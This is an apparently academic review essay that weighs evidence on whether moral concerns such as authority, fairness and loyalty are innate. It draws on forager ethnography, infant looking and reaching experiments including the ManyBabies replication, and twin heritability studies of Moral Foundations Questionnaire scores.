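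As a last resort, bands kill the offender. They often give the task to one of the offender's own relatives, so that no family has a death to avenge. The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded a case among the !Kung in which people attacked a man they feared, who had killed repeatedly. They attacked in broad daylight with little planning, and there were other casualties.

Killings like this are weaker evidence about authority than the ridicule is, since people who respect their leaders also want to stop a murderer. The !Kung sometimes mock a man who puts on airs by calling him "Big Chief", even if he has hurt nobody.

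Boehm's evidence is broad but uneven. He had earlier analysed data from 48 societies, ranging from small bands to settled chiefdoms. For the book, he went through scores of forager ethnographies and found only a few dozen usable reports of people restraining an upstart. He looked for the richest accounts instead of drawing a sample, and he admits that the reports are too few for statistical analysis. They show that foragers on several continents restrain upstarts, but they cannot establish his belief that all or nearly all mobile foragers do.

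Boehm also reports a possible counterexample from Greenland, where a physically powerful shaman killed several times and his frightened neighbours treated him with great "respect". The man was still unpunished when the explorers' account ended. Boehm supposes that the group dealt with him later or that Greenland was an exception, but has no evidence for either.

### Can a sense of rank survive among equals?

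Boehm thinks that even egalitarian foragers have a taste for hierarchy. In his "ambivalence model", humans share contradictory political tendencies with other primates. They want to dominate others, but they hate being dominated. Foragers would not need to mock people who tried to rule if nobody wanted to. In a small band, the majority can restrain these people, but the desire for power remains and can produce chiefs and kings when conditions change. An inborn psychology of rank could therefore have lasted through a long egalitarian period.

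In *The Righteous Mind*, Haidt drew on Boehm's work to propose liberty as a sixth foundation. He argued that people evolved both to resent bullies and tyrants and to respect legitimate authority, and that these reactions conflict. Most people recognise both in themselves. But a theory with one foundation for deferring and another for rebelling can fit any society, from the Hadza to ancient Egypt, unless it predicts which reaction will be stronger and when.

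Neither man's answer fully explains why people respect authority, as opposed to just submitting to it. Other primates submit but show little sign of respect, so the missing part of the explanation is probably something humans do much more than other primates do.

### Respect as a price for learning

In 2001 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White suggested that people benefit from deferring to others because it helps them learn. They distinguished dominance, which a person gains by force or threat, from prestige, which others grant freely. A young hunter can learn a great deal by staying close to the best hunter in camp, but the best hunter has little reason to put up with him. So the young hunter praises him, does him small favours and listens to his opinions in return for being allowed to stay close. Newcomers who do not yet know who is skilled can watch whom others defer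 to.

The two kinds of rank should produce different behaviour. People avoid a man they fear, but they stay close to a man they want to learn from, watching and copying what he does.

Even in the most egalitarian forager groups, according to Cheng's *Dominance, prestige, and leveling*, people give more weight to the opinions of those they regard as successful, although these leaders cannot force anyone to follow. This kind of deference, based on prestige, is largely compatible with egalitarianism. The !Kung, for example, will not tolerate an arrogant leader but accept a capable and modest one. One of Boehm's examples suggests that such respect has limits. When an influential shaman who knew little about hunting tried to lead a hunting party among the Bihor of India, the others ignored him.

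The authority items on the MFQ probably don't measure this kind of deference, however. They cover respect for authority in general, conformity to tradition, disorder, and whether men and women have different roles. One is about whether the respondent, as a soldier, would obey an officer's orders out of duty despite disagreeing with them. None covers respect for skill. A forager who listens closely to the best hunter because of his prestige, but would laugh at him if he gave her an order, could therefore score low.

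The items do not measure fear of the powerful either. They mostly measure approval of offices, rules and a traditional order. Graham and colleagues define the foundation more broadly than their questionnaire measures it, so their definition may well include prestige. But evidence that deference to skill is inborn would not show that the attitudes the MFQ measures are inborn.

### Following a leader to get something done

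People also defer because groups need to make decisions. A foraging band may have to choose where to camp six or more times a year, and a band that splits up loses some of the benefits of sharing food. Garfield, von Rueden and Hagen (2025) argue in *The Multi-Capital Leadership Theory* that people become leaders when their knowledge, strength, allies or wealth let them solve such problems at a net benefit to themselves and their followers. In return, followers accept that one person has more influence than the rest and might exploit it.

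This differs from prestige because followers want a result and don't have to want to learn anything. Their interest in results also explains why they withdraw their support. Among Alaskan whale and seal hunters, a boat leader could lose his position after one season without a kill.

Coordination comes closer than prestige to explaining the soldier's obedience. If everyone who disagrees with a plan goes off alone, the plan fails, so it can be better to follow a leader whose choice seems slightly wrong. Some groups enforce this obedience. Military societies among the Plains Indians had coercive authority, which they used to keep order during buffalo hunts, raids and tribal gatherings. Obedience tied to a particular task should weaken once the task is over, but a soldier who thinks obedience is a duty may obey even when an order helps nobody.

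### Were early humans really egalitarian?

The puzzle depends on the assumption that human ancestors lived in small, mobile bands of equals. In *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, Manvir Singh and Glowacki (2022) argue that this is at most partly true, and that from about 129,000 to 11,500 years ago people lived in many kinds of society, some of them large, settled and unequal.

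They argue in part that recent mobile foragers are poor guides to the past. Farmers and states had taken over many of the richest river valleys and coasts, where larger forager societies could have lived. Contact also changed the foragers who remained. A 1928 report on the !Kung describes hereditary leaders with considerable influence. In one area in the 1950s, an anthropologist found that leaders had no power to coerce and mostly voiced what the group had agreed. Between those dates, state-backed Tswana headmen had taken control of !Kung land. The leaders described in 1928 may never have been able to force anyone, but the !Kung supply some of Boehm's best examples, and some of their resistance to chiefs may be more recent than he assumed.

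Foragers can also build steep hierarchies. The Calusa of Florida barely farmed, yet when the Spanish met them in the 1500s they had a hereditary ruler who collected tribute from 50 to 60 villages. Boehm left settled foragers out of a later database of 150 societies because he thought they were a poor model of the Late Pleistocene. If Singh and Glowacki are right, leaving them out biased the sample toward an egalitarian conclusion.

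Such societies could have mattered even if they were rare. Singh and Glowacki imagine 500 equal-sized patches of land. If people live at !Kung densities in 499 of them and at the highest density known among New Guinean foragers in the remaining one, about a quarter of the population lives in that one patch.

Singh and Glowacki's direct evidence for early hierarchy is much weaker. They list settled or partly settled foragers in 34 regions but classify only 17 of these cases as unequal, the oldest from about 18,000 years ago. Some lavish European burials are older, though archaeologists dispute what they mean. For Africa before 40,000 years ago, they rely on 27 sites where people ate shellfish, fish and other plentiful foods. Recent foragers with such foods often had chiefs, so it is reasonable to suspect that some early ones did too, but food remains cannot show whether they did. Rising seas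 have also covered many of the coasts where archaeologists would most like to look.

In *Farewell to the 'childhood of man'*, Wengrow and Graeber (2015) suggest that Ice Age foragers deliberately switched between hierarchy and equality, perhaps with the seasons. If so, people needed to be able to live under both.

Comparisons of recent foragers have produced mixed results. Singh and Glowacki cite a study of 59 societies, 13 of them foragers, which found that foragers had coercive leaders less often than other societies did. For *Fiercely Egalitarian*, Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025) first searched records of 73 forager cultures. The 400 paragraphs they coded contained more descriptions of hierarchy than of equality, but they warn that their search terms, which concerned status and social classes, may have skewed this result.

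Thomson and colleagues then analysed 666 observations from four African groups with no likely recent common ancestry, which reduces Galton's problem. Leaders in these groups were generally informal and could not coerce people. In the three groups that mostly ate food soon after getting it, people formed coalitions to suppress anyone who tried to rise above the rest, much as Boehm described. The fourth group invested more labour in future returns and used fewer such methods. Boehm's pattern is therefore real, but it may be much less common elsewhere, because the team chose African foragers partly for being among the most egalitarian known.

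### Equality without a love of equality

Researchers also disagree about what makes a society egalitarian. In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) found that supposedly egalitarian societies are often unequal in seven respects, including leadership, gender, age and knowledge, and number of children. They propose calling a society egalitarian if most people can secure their own access to resources, status and autonomy. On this definition, people may resist a chief because they want to run their own lives, even if they don't object to inequality in general.

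An experiment with 117 Hadza adults supports this view. Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues privately gave each person more or fewer banana chips than an unnamed campmate and let them change the division. Eurasia Review's *Egalitarianism Among Hunter-Gatherers* reports that only 40.9% of those who had more gave any away. Hadza camps stay fairly equal anyway, partly because people who have less keep asking for a share.

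This helps explain how people who fiercely defend their independence could still respect some superiors. Older men have ritual or political authority in several mobile Australian societies, for example, and Boehm's account of resistance to bullying applies mainly outside the family.

### Which explanations of deference fit?

| Explanation | Why people defer | When they should stop |
|---|---|---|
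| Primate inheritance | Resistance is dangerous | When the threat has gone |
| Prestige | They want to learn from someone skilled | When the person turns out to be unskilled or has nothing left to teach |
| Coordination | The group does better with a leader | When the leader fails or the task ends |
| Learning in hierarchical societies | They were brought up to regard obedience as right | Possibly never |

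Primate inheritance explains why people everywhere compete for dominance and give way to threats, and humans very likely inherited some of this, since other apes also have hierarchies. But prestige and coordination better explain why the !Kung admire a modest leader. They predict what ethnographers describe, that people respect the competent and withdraw their respect from the arrogant or unsuccessful. Both could rest on inborn tendencies, but prestige may need only a general readiness to learn from successful people, and coordination may need only the ability to see that a plan is working.

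Learning best explains the sense that people ought to obey whoever holds an office. Boehm dates the spread of chiefdoms to about 5,000 years ago, or roughly 200 generations. That is long enough for some genetic change, but nobody has shown any that affected attitudes to authority. Differences in what children are taught also fit this explanation. Many hierarchical societies teach obedience, while Thomson and colleagues cite research on foragers whose parents give children tasks but may also support their right to refuse.

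If Singh and Glowacki are right about the Late Pleistocene, natural selection had far longer to shape respect for positions of authority, at least in some populations. Such respect could then be inborn, but the evidence would have to come from sources other than shell heaps, such as studies of infants who expect others to obey a leader but not a bully.

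## What do infants and toddlers expect of others?

By 21 months, infants seem to expect people to keep obeying a leader but not a bully. Psychologists have also reported early expectations about kindness, equal shares and group membership. In *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers*, Kiley Hamlin (2013) argues that such findings point to an innate "moral core" that stays largely intact throughout life and constrains what experience can add. Because infants cannot talk, the argument depends on what researchers can infer from where they look and what they reach for, and the best-known finding behind it failed to replicate in a very large study.

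### Looking and reaching

Babies tend to look longer at events that surprise them. In a typical looking-time experiment, they watch a scene and then see one of two endings. If they look longer at one ending, they can tell the two apart and probably expected the other. Control conditions can narrow down which feature of the scene they responded to. But a long look cannot show disapproval, because people also stare at things they find unusual but not wrong, such as a man in a swimsuit at the bank.

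Researchers also put two characters side by side and measure which one babies look at more. Here they usually treat a longer look as liking, because the baby is comparing two characters instead of watching something happen. But this means the same behaviour can count as surprise in one study and approval in another, so researchers should say in advance which result they expect.

In a manual choice task, an experimenter who doesn't know which character did what holds out both characters, and the baby reaches for one. This is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a preference. But each baby gives only one answer, and may choose a character because of its position or colour. Researchers vary the sides and colours between babies so that these habits don't bias the result.

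### The helper and the hinderer

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, tested 12 babies aged 6 months and 16 aged 10 months. The babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and fail. Sometimes a helper pushed it up from below, and sometimes a hinderer pushed it down from above. After many repetitions, the babies could reach for either character. All 12 younger babies and 14 of the 16 older ones chose the helper. When the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down instead, babies showed no preference.

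Goldman's *Origins of morality puppet show style* quotes the researchers as writing that such evaluations have "(at least) one crucial component of genuine moral judgements". The babies were judging how strangers treated other strangers and had nothing to gain either way.

Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in 2012. The climber bounced when it reached the top, and babies may have liked whichever character they associated with the bouncing. When Scarf's team made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, babies tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in the new films did not stay fixed on the top of the hill, so babies may not have understood where it wanted to go. Her reply is reasonable, but it also means that the effect depends on a small detail of the puppet.

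### What happened with 1,018 babies?

The largest test of the finding came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 babies in 37 laboratories on five continents. The final sample contained 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. In the social condition, 49.34% chose the helper. In the non-social condition, where an inanimate object replaced the climber, 55.85% chose the character that pushed the object up. Neither figure differed reliably from the 50% expected by chance, or from the other.

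These percentages imply about 300 babies in the social condition, which gives a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. The result is therefore consistent with a very weak preference for the helper, but not with anything close to the 26 out of 28 in the original experiment. Nearly half of the babies tested were excluded, but this could have hidden a strong preference only if they would have favoured the helper much more than the others did, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

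Lucca and colleagues concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or does not exist. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, suggest several reasons why an existing preference might not have shown up. The hill scene may produce smaller effects than one in which a puppet loses its ball. Reaching is an all-or-nothing measure, whereas looking can be measured continuously. Reaching also requires a baby to feel comfortable with an unfamiliar experimenter, and the ManyBabies laboratories tested babies soon after the COVID-19 lockdowns, when babies had met few strangers.

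Woo and colleagues tested 24 babies aged 11 months at home over Zoom. The babies watched filmed puppet shows in which one rabbit always returned a bear's ball and another always ran off with it. When both rabbits appeared together, 22 of the 24 babies looked longer at the helper. On average, babies looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds and the hinderer for 6.6. This is a strong result, but the experiment differed from the ManyBabies one in its scene, measure, setting and the age of the babies, so it cannot show which difference mattered. The lockdown explanation is the least convincing, because wariness might make babies refuse to choose but would not by itself make those who did choose split evenly.

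*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a preprint that combines 181 results from 4,036 children aged up to 32 months, estimates that 64% prefer the kinder or fairer character, with a plausible range of 61% to 68%. It found no evidence of publication bias, although larger studies reported smaller effects. The preference was similar whether children reached or looked, and across different scenes, which counts against two of Woo and colleagues' explanations. A 2018 meta-analysis by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian had found a stronger effect with the ball than with a scene about opening a box. Results did differ between live shows and films, but Woo and colleagues used films too.

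If the true figure is 64%, an experiment with 16 babies would reach statistical significance only about 12% of the time, so we would expect small studies to conflict. A result as lopsided as 26 out of 28 would occur about once in 2,000 experiments. Some preference for helpers probably exists, but the hill experiment is no longer good evidence for it.

### Five-day-old babies

A 6-month-old may have learned what to expect of others from being fed, comforted and ignored. *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested babies about 5 days old at a hospital in Sicily. Each baby saw two looping animations of grey balls, side by side on a screen 30 cm away.

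| What the babies saw | Looking at the kinder event | Looking at the other event |
|---|---|---|
| One ball approached another, or backed away from it | 44.5 seconds | 25.1 seconds |
| One ball pushed a struggling climber up a slope, or down it | 45.6 seconds | 30.1 seconds |
| The same slope scenes, with new babies | 45.2 seconds | 28.2 seconds |

Each row covers 18 babies, 14 of whom looked longer at the kinder event. Separate control groups for the first two experiments saw the same pushes and approaches directed at a ball that never moved by itself, and showed no overall preference.

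Hamlin, who co-wrote the study, argues in *Kindness counts*, a news release from her university, UBC, that learning is an unlikely explanation. Newborns sleep much of the time and see poorly at a distance, so they have probably never watched one person help another. Her argument is persuasive, and it makes the study more relevant to innateness than any experiment with older babies.

It is less clear what the newborns were responding to. The helper pushes the climber in the direction it was already trying to go, while the hinderer reverses it, so newborns might prefer movements that match. The control cannot rule this out, because a ball that never tries to climb has no direction to match. In the second experiment, the preference also came entirely from the first of two trials, in which the control group looked longer at the downward push. The team could not repeat the control condition in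 the third experiment because the lead author changed universities and lost access to newborns.

Geraci and colleagues acknowledge that the babies may have responded to social features, such as one agent acting in line with another, without any sense of good or bad. An inborn preference for coordinated movement could still help a child develop concern for others later, but it would be much less than an inborn care foundation.

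### Expecting equal shares

In 2011 Marco Schmidt and Jessica Sommerville showed 47 babies aged 15 months films of a woman dividing food between two people. The babies looked longer when one person got three portions and the other got one than when both got two. Schmidt and Sommerville then asked the babies to share a toy. Most of those who gave up their favourite had looked longer at the unequal division, while most of those who gave up the toy they liked less had looked longer at the equal one. This suggests that expectations about fairness are connected with how children behave, but each group contained only about a dozen babies.

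Stephanie Sloane, Renée Baillargeon and David Premack tested a few dozen slightly older children in 2012. At 19 months, children looked longer when an experimenter gave two toys to one of two giraffe puppets than when she gave one to each. They did not when the giraffes were inanimate, so a preference for symmetry is unlikely to explain the result. At 21 months, children expected two people to both get a reward if both had tidied up, but not if one had worked while the other played. Children this young may therefore already connect rewards with effort, which Atari and colleagues later called proportionality and distinguished from equality based on adults' answers.

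Babies also seem to prefer people who divide things fairly, and a preference is closer to moral judgment than surprise is. In 2023 Indra Gill and Jessica Sommerville reported that infants expect fair people to help and helpful people to be fair. This fits quite well with an early moral sense but less well with two separate inborn foundations, since infants may begin with a general distinction between nice and nasty people and separate harm from unfairness only later.

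### Taking care of one's own

To test expectations about groups, Jin and Baillargeon (2017) introduced 17-month-olds to women who said which made-up group they belonged to. When one woman then needed help, the children looked longer if another woman ignored her than if the other woman helped, but only when both had named the same group. If the women had named different groups, or no group, the children looked equally long at both outcomes.

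Lin Bian and colleagues then set loyalty against fairness in a 2018 study of children aged 1.5 and 2.5 years. A puppet brought in two or three items and faced two other puppets, one of its own kind and one of a different kind. It then handed out two items.

| How the puppet gave out two items | If it had brought only two | If it had brought three |
|---|---|---|
| One to each puppet | Longer looks | Shorter looks |
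| Both to its own kind | Shorter looks | Longer looks |
| Both to the other kind | Longer looks | Longer looks |

When there were three items, enough for every puppet including the one handing them out, children expected equal treatment. When there were only two, they expected the puppet handing them out to favour its own kind. Neither an expectation of equal shares nor one of favouritism explains both results by itself. Both could follow from a single rule that people look after their own group first and divide fairly if there is enough for everyone. Loyalty and fairness might then be parts of one system for sharing things out.

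These experiments also cover only a small part of the loyalty foundation. Favouring one's own group when biscuits or toys are at stake is very different from sacrificing oneself for the group or hating traitors, and there is little evidence on whether toddlers expect either of those.

Babies don't always prefer helpers. In 2013 Hamlin and colleagues let babies of 9 and 14 months choose between snacks, then showed them a puppet that preferred the snack they had rejected. The babies tended to prefer characters that treated this puppet badly. Early social preferences may therefore include something less admirable than compassion, although a puppet that likes a different snack is hardly comparable to a member of an enemy group.

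### Winners, leaders and bullies

In 2011, Lotte Thomsen and colleagues showed babies animated blocks with eyes and mouths. A large block and a small one tried to cross a platform in opposite directions and blocked each other's way, until one bowed down and moved aside. Babies aged 10 to 13 months looked longer when the large block gave way, but 8-month-olds did not. The older babies seem to have expected the larger block to win, but this is a prediction about power, which a child could make without respecting the winner.

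Ashley Thomas and colleagues showed in 2018 that winning can also affect whom children like. Toddlers aged 21 to 31 months tended to choose a puppet that got its way because another gave in, but they avoided one that won by knocking the other over. A year later, Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka reported that younger babies, aged 10 to 16 months, preferred the puppet that gave in. A liking for high-ranking individuals therefore seems to appear during the second year, and genes and experience could both be responsible for it.

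Margoni, Baillargeon and Surian (2018) come closest to testing respect for authority. In their study, 21-month-olds watched three characters either bow to a leader or get hit by a bully. The leader or bully then told them to go to bed, and they obeyed. After she left, they either stayed in bed or got up again. Children looked longer when the characters disobeyed the absent leader, so they apparently expected the characters to keep obeying her. They looked equally long at both outcomes when the bully was absent, but did expect the characters to obey if she stayed in the room.

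This experiment is an advance, because Graham and colleagues had no infant evidence for authority in 2013 and studies of other primates have not separated respect from fear. But by 21 months, children have been sent to bed hundreds of times by parents who then leave the room, so they have had plenty of chances to learn which adults people obey. They may also expect followers to obey a leader without thinking that the followers should.

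### Why is purity so hard to find?

There is still no good evidence from infants for a purity foundation. Babies' inborn dislike of bitter food is only a reaction to taste, and they happily put dirty things in their mouths. In the 1980s the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues found that many children under about seven would drink from a glass after an experimenter had removed an insect from it. Other researchers have found that children of three or four understand that such a drink may be unsafe, so the age at which children seem to understand contamination depends partly on how adults ask them about it.

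Zoe Liberman and colleagues found one possible forerunner in 2016. At about 14 months, babies expected people from the same social group to like the same food, but not people from different groups. But when someone reacted to a food with disgust, the babies expected people from both groups to dislike it. Babies may thus treat disgust as a warning that applies to everyone, which would help them avoid poison and disease. Like other primates' caution about soiled food, this falls short of a moral concern. To show a moral concern, babies would have to avoid people because they ate something contaminated, and not just because they behaved strangely.

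### Does early mean innate?

An expectation that appears by 15 months is unlikely to come from explicit teaching, but babies can learn a great deal without instruction, and by that age they have seen food shared at many meals. In a 2017 study of 150 babies aged 6 to 15 months, Talee Ziv and Sommerville found that the expectation of equal shares developed between 6 and 12 months. During that period, babies who had begun to share things themselves were more likely to have it. Among older babies, having siblings also predicted how strongly they reacted to unequal shares. Other researchers have reported such expectations at 4 months, so the timing remains uncertain, but the connection with siblings is what one would expect if experience matters.

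Small samples are as serious a problem as learning. *ManyBabies 3* reports that the network's first project confirmed the classic finding that babies prefer the sing-song speech adults use with them, but that results from three recent projects challenge the studies they followed. No project of this kind has tested the experiments above on loyalty or authority. They may well replicate, but taking the 2007 result at face value was overconfident, and there are fewer studies supporting loyalty and authority.

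Several of these studies also share researchers. Baillargeon co-wrote the 2012 study of fairness, both studies of groups and the study of leaders and bullies. Hamlin co-wrote the original hill experiment, the newborn study and the 2026 puppet study. Researchers tend to reuse their methods and their judgments about which babies to exclude, so a successful replication by an unconnected laboratory would be more convincing than another by the same group. The overlap does not make the work unreliable, and Hamlin took part in the replication that failed.

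Even solid results would not show whether babies judge behaviour or only predict it. A baby who expects a woman to help her friend may have worked out that the two are close. In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, infants expected a helper to help again only when the recipient was the same. That suggests they had learned who cares about whom, rather than that the helper was a good person. But other studies, including Gill and Sommerville's, have found that infants also expect helpers to help new people, so the question isn't settled.

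Woo and colleagues also tested how babies treat characters that behave inconsistently. In one experiment, one rabbit acted the same way four times and then did the opposite once, while another always acted the same way. Only 27 of 48 babies looked longer at the rabbit that had been kinder overall, and the group showed no clear sign of noticing the change. When the inconsistent act came first, 35 of 69 babies looked longer at the kinder rabbit. Adults usually notice when someone steals once after four kind acts. These babies may have the beginnings of moral judgment but be unable to keep track of mixed evidence yet, or they may not have been judging character at all.

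### Where children's fairness diverges

If children start with a similar sense of fairness, researchers should be able to see where their cultures begin to change it. Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter offered sweets to both children, and one child could accept the offer for the pair or reject it, which left both with nothing.

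By middle childhood, children in all seven societies were rejecting offers that gave the other child more, although this began at different ages. A child who rejected one sweet to stop a partner getting four was making a sacrifice to prevent inequality, or at least to avoid ending up with less. But envy would lead to the same choice, even in a child with no concern for fairness.

Children were much less likely to reject offers that gave them the larger share. They did so in only three of the societies, Canada, Uganda and the United States, and only at older ages. These rejections are better evidence of a moral concern, because the child gives up an advantage for the sake of equality. Culture also seems to influence them most.

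The pattern fits an inborn first draft that experience revises, but it also fits learning, since children everywhere have reason to object when they get less, while only some communities may teach them to object when they get more. Toddlers look longer at an unequal division several years before children will give up sweets to avoid one, so expecting fairness from others evidently does not ensure that a child will practise it. Most of the infant experiments took place in North America and Europe. Running them in Peru and Senegal would help to show whether children there start with the same expectations and diverge later, or differ from the beginning.

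## How heritable are the moral foundations in twin studies?

People who grow up in the same society still disagree about how much loyalty, obedience or purity matters. Twin studies estimate how much of that disagreement is associated with genetic differences. For the binding foundations, estimates so far range from zero to 66%, and some of the conflicting estimates appear to come from the same twins.

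Heritability describes differences within a population and ranges from 0 to 100%. *Heritability* explains that if everyone had the same DNA, people would differ much less in eye colour and somewhat less in height. A heritability of 40% for respect for authority would mean that 40% of the variation in people's authority scores is associated with variation in their genes. It would not mean that genes supply 40% of any one person's respect, or show whether the foundation itself is inborn.

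### How the twin method works

Identical twins have almost the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variation, like other siblings. Both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, genes are the likely reason.

Researchers divide the differences between people into three parts. The genetic part is A. The shared environment, C, covers whatever makes siblings raised together alike for reasons other than genes, such as their parents' religion. The non-shared environment, E, covers whatever makes twins differ, such as having different friends or jobs. These parts add up to 1, and they predict how closely twins should resemble each other:

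identical twins' correlation = A + C

fraternal twins' correlation = A/2 + C

Suppose authority scores correlate at 0.40 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins. The difference of 0.15 is half of A, so A is 0.30. A and C add up to 0.40, so C is 0.10. The remaining 0.60 is E, which also includes measurement error, since one twin's careless answers do not affect the other's.

### Equal environments and random mating

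The calculation assumes that identical twins are not made more alike by their environments than fraternal twins are. This may be false. Parents may treat identical twins more similarly, and identical twins may stay closer as adults and talk more about religion and politics. If these experiences raised the correlation between identical twins by 0.05, the heritability estimate would be 0.10 too high.

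The twin method also assumes that people choose partners at random with respect to the trait. This is probably false for the binding foundations, because people tend to marry others who share their religion and politics. When parents are genetically alike for a trait, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic variation. Suppose they share 65% of it, and the trait is 40% genetic with no influence from the family environment. The correlations would be 0.40 for identical twins and 0.26 for fraternal twins, and the standard formula would give a heritability of 28% instead of 40% and a shared environment of 12% instead of zero.

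These two errors push heritability estimates in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Hufer, Kornadt and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic and Environmental Variation in Political Orientation in Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, warn that the classical twin design has restrictive assumptions, some of which are easily violated, so they studied whole twin families instead. Data on parents and other siblings let researchers estimate how alike spouses are, though such designs need assumptions of their own.

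### The Australian twins

In 2016, Kevin Smith, Peter Hatemi and colleagues published the first direct test of whether the moral foundations are heritable. They had surveyed Australian twins in about 2008 and again about two years later. The first survey included 250 complete pairs and measured each foundation with two questions. The second used a 20-item version of the MFQ, with four questions for each foundation.

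Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant genetic influence on any of the five foundations. They also used the 20-item version to estimate a single binding factor, which is whatever leads the same people to score high on loyalty, authority and purity. This factor showed no genetic influence, but the shared environment accounted for 40 to 46% of the differences between people. Moral foundations scores from the two surveys correlated at only 0.33, compared with 0.72 for political ideology. They concluded that there was little evidence that moral foundations are heritable, or stable enough to explain people's politics.

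In April 2016, Haidt replied in *Are moral foundations heritable?* that the researchers had barely measured moral foundations in the first survey. He had made the same criticism in 2014, when he reviewed an earlier version of the paper for a different journal. He called their general approach sound but said that two questions per foundation were too few. Three of the ten questions were also among the worst of the 40 that his group had originally tried, and the group had dropped them from the standard MFQ.

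To estimate how much this mattered, Haidt used the answers of 28,596 people who took the original 40-item questionnaire. He calculated each scale's reliability, or how consistently it measures something, with a statistic called alpha. Alpha approaches 1 when people who score high on one question in a scale also score high on the others.

| Version | Questions per foundation | Average reliability | Average strength of correlation with ideology |
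|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MFQ | 6 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Short MFQ | 4 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| First Australian survey | 2 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

These figures come from Haidt's own sample. The twins' answers gave higher reliabilities, but Haidt thinks those were misleading because all ten questions asked how relevant something was to right and wrong. Some people rate nearly everything as relevant and others use the middle of the scale, so answers to any two such questions will correlate. In his data, 20 relevance questions about five supposedly different concerns had an alpha of 0.85 when he treated them as one scale, while 20 questions in the "judgments" format had an alpha of 0.73. The gap between the formats was wider in a nationally representative American sample.

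Smith and colleagues had also defended their two-question scales by showing that, in another dataset, they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with the four-question scales. Haidt pointed out that the longer scales included the same two questions. He generated four columns of random numbers, and the average of two columns correlated at 0.74 with the average of all four. The shared questions alone could therefore explain the correlations near 0.73, but a correlation of 0.88 is much higher than they would produce.

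### How much could measurement error hide?

Random error lowers the correlations for both kinds of twins in proportion, so

measured heritability = true heritability × reliability

If the true heritability were 45% and the reliability 0.53, researchers would measure about 24%. With the full MFQ they would measure about 33%.

The small number of twins made such an effect even harder to detect. If half of the 250 pairs were identical and the correlations matched the earlier example (0.40 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins), the estimated heritability would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 44 percentage points. A study of this size would usually fail to detect a measured heritability of 24%. The lack of significant results for the separate foundations in the first survey is therefore very weak evidence that genes have no influence on them.

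Haidt's reply is weaker against the result for the binding factor. Random error lowers the genetic and shared-environment estimates alike and raises the non-shared estimate, so it cannot turn a genetic influence into a shared-environment influence of 40% or more. Similarity between parents could inflate the shared-environment estimate, but in the example above it shifted that estimate by only 12 percentage points. Chance could account for more of the result, given the size of the study, but the result still favours upbringing over genes.

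Smith and Hatemi (2020), in *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, reanalysed the Australian data in a way meant to make heritability look as high as possible. They ignored the division into five foundations and differences between the sexes. They also removed every question on which fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical twins, which guaranteed that they would find some heritability. Even so, they estimated heritability at only 12 to 14% with the ten-item questionnaire and 23 to 24% with the 20-item one. Models with no genetic influence fitted the data just as well.

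This makes a very high heritability for these scores unlikely, but the measurement problem remains. Removing unfavourable questions cannot make the remaining ones more reliable, and estimates roughly doubled with the longer questionnaire. A model without genes fits "just as well", but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in a small twin study a model without shared environment may fit equally well.

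### Do people's foundation scores change?

Measurement error also makes people seem more changeable than they are. Haidt compares the Australian study to having an eight-year-old draw one mountain and someone else photograph another, then repeating both two years later. The drawings would differ much more than the photographs, but that wouldn't mean the first mountain had moved. Smith and colleagues measured ideology with 23 questions.

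Psychologists can correct for this roughly by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With Haidt's figures of 0.53 for the first survey and 0.71 for the second, the correlation rises from 0.33 to about 0.54. If both scores came from two-question scales, it rises to 0.62. Both figures are still below the 0.72 for ideology, which would also rise if corrected. So people's foundation scores probably do change more than their ideology does, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

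The low correlation also limits the heritability that could be found in the first survey. People are unlikely to resemble their identical twin much more closely than they resemble themselves two years later. A heritability much above a third would have been surprising with scores this unstable, even if genes strongly influenced the underlying concerns.

Smith and colleagues found little evidence that changes in people's moral foundations accounted for changes in their political attitudes. Haidt denies that the theory predicts such a link. He writes that having children may make people value authority more without changing which party they support, because ideology is also a social identity. That is plausible for small changes in moral foundations, and he adds that large ones might have a detectable effect.

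Political attitudes may also influence MFQ scores. *Remapping the foundations of morality* cites further work by Hatemi and colleagues, using several samples, which concluded that the scores reflect political attitudes and do not cause them. Differences in measurement quality could bias such comparisons too, since the better-measured trait tends to look like the cause. But if people adjust their answers to match their politics, a twin study of the binding foundations will partly measure how families pass on politics.

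### Care and authority in German twins

Christian Kandler and colleagues analysed 102 identical and 171 fraternal pairs of German twins. They tried to separate out measurement error by statistically estimating the concern behind a person's answers to several questions.

| Foundation | Genetic | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 76% | about 3% | 21% |
| Fairness | 44% | about 6% | 50% |
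| Loyalty | about 12% | 26% | 62% |
| Authority | about 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Purity | 22% | 33% | 45% |

The figures marked "about" are what remains after subtracting the others from 100%.

Kandler and colleagues found that differences in care and fairness were mostly associated with genes and with each twin's own experiences. For loyalty and authority, the shared environment mattered more than genes did. One factor common to care, fairness and loyalty accounted for most of the genetic influence on those three. Another factor, common to loyalty, authority and purity, accounted for most of the shared environment's influence on them.

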